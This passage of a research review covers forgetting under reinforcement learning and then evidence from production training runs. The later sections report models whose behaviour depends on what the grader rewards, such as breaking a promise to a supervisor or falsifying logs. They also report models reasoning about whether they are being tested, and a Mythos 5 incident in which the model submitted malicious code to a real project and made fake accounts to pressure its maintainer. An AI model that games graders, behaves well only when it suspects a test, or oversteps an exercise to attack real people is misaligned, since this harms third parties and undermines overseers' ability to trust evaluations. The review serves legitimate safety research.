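Kumar, Zhang and colleagues reported much more severe forgetting under reinforcement learning in *CFA* (November 2026). They used Qwen3-VL models, which take images and text as input, in sizes of 2, 4 and 8 billion weights, and trained each on navigation, questions from medical books, or puzzles. They then tested the models on ten other benchmarks covering mathematics, science, charts, documents, general questions about images and counting objects.

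The worst case without an added safeguard was the smallest model trained on medical questions, which reached 99.8% accuracy on them but scored 67% lower than the original model on counting objects. Scores for science and reasoning improved in the same runs, so the average stayed roughly flat. For example, if one benchmark falls by 67% and the other nine rise by 7.5%, the average change is close to zero. Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting the average change for the worst benchmark, the worst two, the worst three and so on, so that a single collapse remains visible.

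These results are compatible with reinforcement learning causing less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. On the same medical task, supervised fine-tuning lowered the smallest model's score on its worst benchmark by 78.8%. Kumar and colleagues also found far less forgetting in four text-only models, like the language models in *RL's Razor*.

The difference may also depend on how much a model already knows about the new task. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with digits and clothing, but first trained their network on clothing alone, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' network had already learned something about both. Reinforcement learning on digits then reduced the accuracy of Kumar and colleagues' network on clothing from 88.7% to 16.7%. When a model rarely produces a good answer at first, even reinforcement learning may have to change it a lot.

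Existing remedies for forgetting were unreliable. Penalizing KL divergence from the original model on prompts from the new task often helped, but in one case the score on the worst-affected benchmark still fell by 36.0%. This is some evidence against using new-task KL alone to predict forgetting, although a weak penalty can still allow a large shift. With elastic weight consolidation, which restricts changes to weights that seemed important to the original model, document-reading performance fell by as much as 94.1%. Kumar and colleagues think the method's estimates of importance became outdated as training changed the weights.

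The researchers' own method, content-free anchoring, uses strings of random tokens. Before training, they run the original model on the strings and save an average token vector that summarizes its prediction at each position. During training, a penalty discourages changes to these averages. With 1,280 strings, the performance loss on the worst-affected benchmark ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% across all nine combinations of model size and task. Given enough strings, random text generally protected the models at least as well as a selection of real examples.

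The method indirectly measures some structure that would otherwise go unmeasured. A change that damages counting can also alter predictions on random text, because the two share weights. Kumar and colleagues show mathematically that the method does not protect against changes that leave predictions on the random text the same. By the same reasoning, a hidden behaviour might get little protection if random text never activates it or anything that shares its weights. The penalty could also preserve an unwanted habit as easily as a useful skill, because it does not distinguish between them.

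### Forgetting on a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning can also erode abilities even when the training questions never change. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, traced part of this loss to the model's influence on its own training data. They used GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same question, so a question has no effect on the model's weights if its answers are all right or all wrong. As the model changes, different questions affect its weights and it learns from different answers.

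To isolate this effect, the researchers saved correct answers from reinforcement learning runs on logic puzzles, mathematics and coding. They fine-tuned new copies of the starting models on these answers, either in their original order or shuffled. They tested six combinations of model and subject, using Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. For each test question, they compared the model's current success rate with its highest rate at any earlier checkpoint. The average shortfall was larger with the original order in all six combinations. For Llama on coding, it was 12.4 percentage points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order.

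Both copies saw the same answers, so the difference came from the order of the answers. Shen and colleagues found similar forgetting when they kept questions that the model always answered correctly, so the disappearance of those questions cannot fully explain the forgetting. The original order produced higher peaks in all six cases but lower final accuracy in four of them.

Mixing earlier correct answers into reinforcement learning reduced the losses. In mathematics, this replay cut Qwen3-8B-Base's average shortfall from 17.5 points to 4.5 and raised its final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. The benefit was largest on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model mostly stopped improving on these puzzles within 150 steps because it no longer produced correct answers to most training questions. Replay raised final accuracy from 31.8% to 58.6%.

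A KL penalty was less dependable than replay. It pulls the model towards its original state, so it doesn't directly protect abilities learned during reinforcement learning. In coding, where the original model could already solve nearly all the problems given enough tries, the penalty preserved most of that ability. In mathematics, the model forgot more with the penalty than with replay. At high learning rates, training sometimes collapsed despite the penalty, but replay prevented collapse at the rates tested.

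### One try and many tries

Shen and colleagues also measured pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries. If a single try succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k can get worse even as average accuracy improves. For example, training might raise a model's success rate on question A from 30% to 80% but lower its rate on question B from 2% to 0.1%.

| Number of tries | A before | B before | Average before | A after | B after | Average after |
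|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 80% | 0.1% | 40% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 14.9% | 54.6% | 100% | 0.8% | 50.4% |
| 256 | 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 100% | 22.6% | 61.3% |

Over 256 tries, the loss on question B matters far more than the gain on question A, because the original model would almost certainly have solved A anyway.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, coding and questions about images. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems on one try, but the models they started from solved more when both had tens or hundreds of tries. In one run, single-try accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding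 solutions it could already produce, without giving it fundamentally new ways to reason.

The researchers checked whether the original models were reaching correct answers only by lucky guesses. Among grade-school problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the original model gave at least one solution with valid reasoning on 24 of 25, and the trained model did so on 23 of 25. They also tested whether the trained model's answers had become less varied. Raising its sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, restored the original variety but closed only part of the gap between the two models.

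There is less evidence that the original model already contained the trained model's reasoning. Yue and colleagues showed that the original model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems. They also compared which problems each model could solve, across a broader set, and found that the trained model solved very few that the original could not.

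In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a mathematics dataset and tracked its results on individual problems. The trained model could solve some problems that the original had failed in all 256 tries, but it could no longer solve a larger number that the original could. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model gains new abilities.

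Some of these changes are sampling noise. If a model fails 256 times at one checkpoint and succeeds once in 256 tries at another, its true success rate may not have changed at all. Given one success among the two sets of tries, it has an even chance of landing in the second set. If there are c successes and the success rate is the same at both checkpoints, the probability that all of them land in the second set is

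C(256, c) / C(512, c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. This is about 3% for five successes and less than 1% for seven. The same test applies to problems that seem to disappear.

Yuan and colleagues attribute much of the decline to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. A model that succeeds once in eight tries will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256, so further improvement on that problem can barely raise pass@256. The updates still affect the model's performance on other problems. On two harder benchmarks, training from the fifth pass to the twentieth raised average single-try accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Updating the model only on problems with no success in eight tries raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

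They turned this into a training method that gives more weight to problems with few successes and drops those with many. The trained model's pass@256 matched or exceeded the original model's on four benchmarks. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3%, was only three more problems solved on a 30-problem competition test.

### Where the losses fall

The losses are concentrated among problems that the original model rarely solved. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics. Single-try accuracy rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, about as much as results varied between runs. But pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points on problems that the original model solved less than 10% of the time yet had a fair chance of solving in 256 tries.

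When a model rarely solves a problem, training seldom has a correct answer to reinforce. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, eight tries all fail with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%, and an ordinary GRPO update then gets no signal from that problem. Updates from other problems still change the weights used to solve it. Zhou applied a KL penalty only to problems that the original model had failed eight times out of eight, and trained normally on the rest. This raised pass@256 to 73.0% and single-try accuracy to 29.0%.

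Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that losses may come first and gains later. In their simplified model, which considers a single choice between tokens, the expected change in the score z that determines a token's probability is

η π(v) [(1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u)]

where π(v) is the probability of token v, A(v) is its advantage over the average reward, and the sum covers all the other tokens. The factor π(v) favours tokens that are already common. If two tokens are equally good and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.01, the score of the first rises 30 times as fast.

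Once the common token's probability approaches 1, its score grows slowly. A rare token that leads to more reward can then overtake it, unless the rare token has already become so unlikely that the model never samples it. Yao and colleagues use this to explain why some studies of longer training report new solutions. Yuan and colleagues, however, saw pass@256 decline over their longer run, so longer training does not always help.

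### Lost abilities and unlikely answers

Falling pass@k shows that correct answers have become less likely, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the structure that produces them. In the earlier example, the trained model would still have a 99.4% chance of solving question B given about 5,200 tries instead of 256. A problem that a model fails in all 256 tries could still have a true success rate of about 1%.

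A small drop in a model's success rate at each step can make a long solution very rare. If that rate falls from 99% to 96%, the chance of completing a 200-step solution falls from 13% to 0.03%, even though the model may understand every step almost as well as before.

Shen and colleagues' results have the same limitation. Their models became less likely to reproduce earlier correct answers, which could reflect suppression, partial decay or erasure. Recovery with replay doesn't show which of these happened, because replay retrains the model on the correct answers.

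The largest losses that Kumar and colleagues report are harder to attribute to bad luck in sampling. After training, the models still wrote fluent, well-organised reasoning, but it no longer matched the picture. They described objects that were not there, took shortcuts or skipped checks. The models may have lost the visual information needed for counting, or they may only have stopped using it. A probe for the number of objects, fitted to the activations of both the original and trained models, would help distinguish these possibilities. If the probe still worked on new images, activation patching could test whether restoring the old connection to the answer also restored counting.

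The comparisons of representations and circuits are evidence of internal change, but neither shows that an ability was erased. For example, an attention head may no longer be part of a circuit because another head now performs the same function.

When the trained model no longer solves a problem within k attempts (pass@k), researchers could take correct solutions saved from the original model and test whether the trained model still assigns them more probability than wrong solutions of similar length. They could also give the trained model the first few lines of a saved solution and see whether it finishes the rest. If it does, that would suggest training suppressed the opening steps, though the result would show less about what abilities the model retained if those lines revealed the main idea.

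A relearning test would be more decisive. Researchers could teach a new skill to one of two otherwise identical models, put both through the same reinforcement learning on an unrelated task, and then teach the skill to both. If the model that had already been taught the skill learned it no faster than the other, and probes also found no trace of it, that would be good evidence that reinforcement learning had erased the skill.

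## Evidence from production training runs

Production models contain no planted behaviour to track, so researchers have to guess what training might have built or left in place. Much recent work examines whether a model behaves well only because it expects to be graded or recognises a test. Reward alone would not remove such a habit as long as it produces the same outputs as a better motive would.

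### One training run at four points

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. For example, when a late checkpoint was asked for an odd number, it disregarded the request because a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

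An ordinary score can miss whether a model follows its grader or its developers. Suppose the model does what satisfies the grader a fraction *g* of the time and what its developers want the rest of the time. When the same action does both, the model always takes it and gets a perfect score for any *g* from 0 to 1. The fraction *g* affects the model's behavior only when the two actions differ.

Højmark and colleagues therefore made them disagree. They could have described the disagreement in a prompt, but a model might not believe the description, or might recognise it as a test. Instead, they fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy read that the grader rewards a feature *f* and that the developers prefer its opposite, and another copy read the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.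 The researchers then measured

R(grader wants *f*, developers don't) − R(developers want *f*, grader doesn't)

where R is how often *f* appears in the model's work. In the simple model the two rates are *g* and 1 − *g*, so the gap is 2*g* − 1. It is −1 for a model that always follows its developers and 1 for a model that always follows the grader.

The features were harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents covered four parties, namely the grader, OpenAI's leadership, users and a fictional European law. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from early to late in training, whichever party it was paired with. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear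 on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better. The small changes between the other parties are only partial evidence against this, because better absorption would not create a gap where the model had no preference to begin with. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and found that none adequately accounted for the results.

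They repeated the experiment with honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

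In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. A developer who tested only models that believed the grader rewarded honesty would have thought the late checkpoint was an improvement, because it kept its promise 91% of the time, compared with 76% for the early one. The other column shows that its honesty had become far more dependent on the grader. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

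The growth fits the prediction that varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. It also suggests that reward-seeking was not strictly unmeasured, because it may have helped the model earn reward. Højmark and colleagues cite a related case in which Anthropic found that suppressing a representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5 lowered the model's training reward. The o3 result therefore provides little evidence about structure that has no effect on reward.

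Højmark and colleagues tested the method on cases where they knew the right answer. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party every time on short programming tasks, but on three other evaluations the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The method also assumes that fine-tuning changes only the intended beliefs, which the researchers did not check broadly on unrelated tasks.

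### Reasoning about graders and tests

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the same o3 run also increased "metagaming" in the model's reasoning. This is its term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story a task presents. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of reasoning that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run had not trained the model on those tests. On tests of ability, that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in general still increased.

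Longer reasoning does not explain the rise in metagaming. On a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify logs, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Measuring only the model's behavior could also miss the change. On a survey in which the model could conceal power-seeking answers from a safety board, it reasoned about oversight increasingly often, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it began.

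OpenAI then compared the end of this run with the released o3, which had also received alignment training. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. On a test where high scores would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the log task, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

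The log result looks like removal, but OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model now behaved well for better reasons or had only stopped writing down its old reasons. Models can represent a grader without mentioning it. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

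OpenAI could investigate this by fitting a probe for grader awareness to each version of o3 and testing it on log tasks where the model wrote nothing about oversight. If the probe still worked on the released version, researchers could turn down the feature it detects and see whether the misconduct returned.

Metagaming also occurs in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about one in 10,000 internal conversations with its coding agent and about three in 10,000 ChatGPT responses. These rates include only reasoning that the model wrote out and the monitor detected.

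### Whether good traits survive later pressure

A trait that developers want can also be hard to remove. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained an OpenAI model with reinforcement learning in which 5% of the data rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They gave a comparison model the same amount of training on standard data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of safety and helpfulness. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

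The effect extended to behaviour far from the training data. When the added data covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The improvement depended on the reward, since training on the same multi-domain conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations.

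The researchers then tried to override the traits with prompts. An instruction to give bad medical advice lowered the comparison model's average score on health and mental-health evaluations by 0.251, from 0.395 to 0.144. It lowered the score of the model with trained traits by 0.119, from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful medical advice improved both models' scores by similar amounts, so the model with trained traits had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

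Jagadeesh and colleagues tested persistence more directly by fine-tuning models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers and measuring how far the models' scores fell.

| Evaluation | Loss without earlier reinforcement learning | Loss after training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
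| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The earlier training gave only modest protection for medical answers, which the harmful training targeted, and much more for behavior that the medical data did not test. Judging by the model's outputs, the narrow training left most of an unmeasured trait in place.

However, the comparison model had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues could not tell whether the beneficial data caused the protection. A large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might entrench behaviour in the same way. If so, it could also entrench unwanted traits. The experiment also doesn't show what happened inside the models, so the medical training may have removed the comparison model's good traits or only suppressed them.

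### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

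*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested Mythos 5 and other models in 100 simulated exercises where they could attack an unrelated third party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also wrote that they might be in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

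These results could mean that the newer models have lost the tendency to attack, or that they hold back when they suspect a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in a fraction *s* of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks at rate *a* in the rest. Its overall attack rate is then

(1 − *s*)*a*

For Mythos 5, with *s* at 0.02, *a* would be about 61%. A newer model with an overall rate of 1% might never suspect a test, in which case *a* would be 1%. Or *a* might still be 61%, with the model suspecting a test in about 98% of runs. These two possible models would score the same here, but in a setting that neither recognised as a test, the first would attack 1% of the time and the second 61%. Counting written suspicions would not reliably distinguish them, because a model may suspect a test without writing that it does. In *Sleeper Agents*, planted behaviours similarly disappeared on the training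 prompts but remained fully active when the real trigger appeared.

In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues summarised the original incident up to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, then had several models continue from there with simulated tools. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack, even in versions of the scenario where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. So did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had never delivered malicious code in the 100 exercises. For these three models, low rates in the exercises did not mean that the tendency was gone, since starting them partway through an attack was enough to bring it out.

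Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replay either, so its tendency to attack may really be gone. But its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, which the researchers think may partly explain its better behavior.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even when the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model increasingly acknowledged this when asked, but still attacked. When the summary also included an instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples. A test that only asked the model whether the attack was acceptable would have missed this behavior.

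Anthropic is more confident that training has improved the newer models. It investigated separate incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems during security exercises, and found that Mythos 5 had read the evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing. This biased reasoning has generally declined across Anthropic's production models, and adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced it on a new evaluation. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would act in a real one.

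The incidents also show that ordinary testing can miss serious misconduct. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed any this serious, and they had never included a security exercise with mixed signs of being real and no permitted solution.

### Missing controls

Researchers who plant a behaviour can compare the model with a copy that never had it. Højmark and colleagues could compare o3 only with earlier versions of itself, which shows that reward-seeking grew but not which part of the training caused it. An equally long run on tasks where thinking about the grader gave no advantage would help isolate the cause. The comparison between Claude models is weaker still, because they are separate products whose training may differ in many ways. If a newer model lacks the tendency to attack, training may have removed it, or it may never have formed.

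The evidence also lacks repeated training runs. The uncertainty estimates in the o3 study reflect how much a model's answers vary from sample to sample, and a second training run could differ by much more. In the small sycophancy experiments by Soubki and colleagues, runs with the same hint accuracy sometimes ended with opposite habits. OpenAI did see metagaming increase in more recent runs, so the evidence for that finding is not limited to o3. The test on the open model Olmo 3 found no comparable rise in reward-seeking.

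The weights of o3 and the Claude models are not public, so outside researchers can't independently probe the models, alter their activations or run relearning tests. Järviniemi and colleagues had access to the models' full written reasoning, but they note that it comes from the models under investigation and is hard to verify. Anthropic could examine Mythos 5's activations from its own incident, and found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state warranted.
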